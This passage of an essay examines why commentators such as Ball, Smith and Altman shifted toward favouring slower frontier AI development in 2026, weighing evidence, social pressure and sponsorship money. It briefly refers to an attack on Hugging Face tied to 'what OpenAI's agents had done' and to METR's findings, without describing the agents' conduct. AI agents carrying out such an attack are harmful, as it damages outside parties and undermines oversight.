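It may also be hard to tell whether anyone has slowed down. In the ChinaTalk podcast episode *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Without an agreed measure, any company that promised to slow down could claim to have done so.

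### Evidence, pressure and pay

The order of events is the best guide to why these views changed, though it can't prove a cause. Smith became more worried in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain the change. Pressure from an employer can't either, because he works for himself. He had talked with AI safety researchers at a Christmas party and found the conversation surprisingly productive, which may have led him to think more about the subject. But he came away worried about terrorists rather than sharing the researchers' usual fears, and he was still impatient with Yudkowsky.

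Ball's views before and after he joined OpenAI in July 2026 have to be considered separately. He had already supported SB 53 and written about recursive self-improvement by then, so the job can't have caused either, unless he was already hoping to work there, and there is no evidence that he was. OpenAI may have hired him partly because his views had moved close to its own.

Ball's September post is harder to explain. In the same week, according to Exame, Altman told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing frontier development, possibly together with its competitors. Ball may have influenced Altman, or found it easier to say something his boss agreed with. Both may also have been reacting to what OpenAI's agents had done. Their public statements are consistent with all three explanations.

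Social pressure is just as hard to separate from evidence. Ball, Altman, Amodei and Musk all spoke in favor of coordination or slower development within about a week of one another, two months after the attack. They may have been following one another, or they may have been responding to the same news, since METR's detailed findings appeared only in late August.

The wider public had other reasons to listen. On ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun said that the attack had attracted only modest attention by mid-August, when politicians were talking mostly about data centers. Public attention grew when anger about data centers combined with new details of the attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had gone public with his fears. Smith's prediction that people act only after a small version of a disaster has held up fairly well so far, though unrelated anger about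 data centers also contributed.

Money could also encourage writers to stay calm. Decker's and Hanania's posts carried advertisements from Mechanize, the job-automation company. Decker promised that his views were independent of his sponsor. That may be true, but readers can't easily verify it, just as they can't easily verify Ball's independence from his employer, OpenAI. If Ball publicly disagreed with OpenAI over a specific bill, that would be better evidence of independence than a disclaimer.
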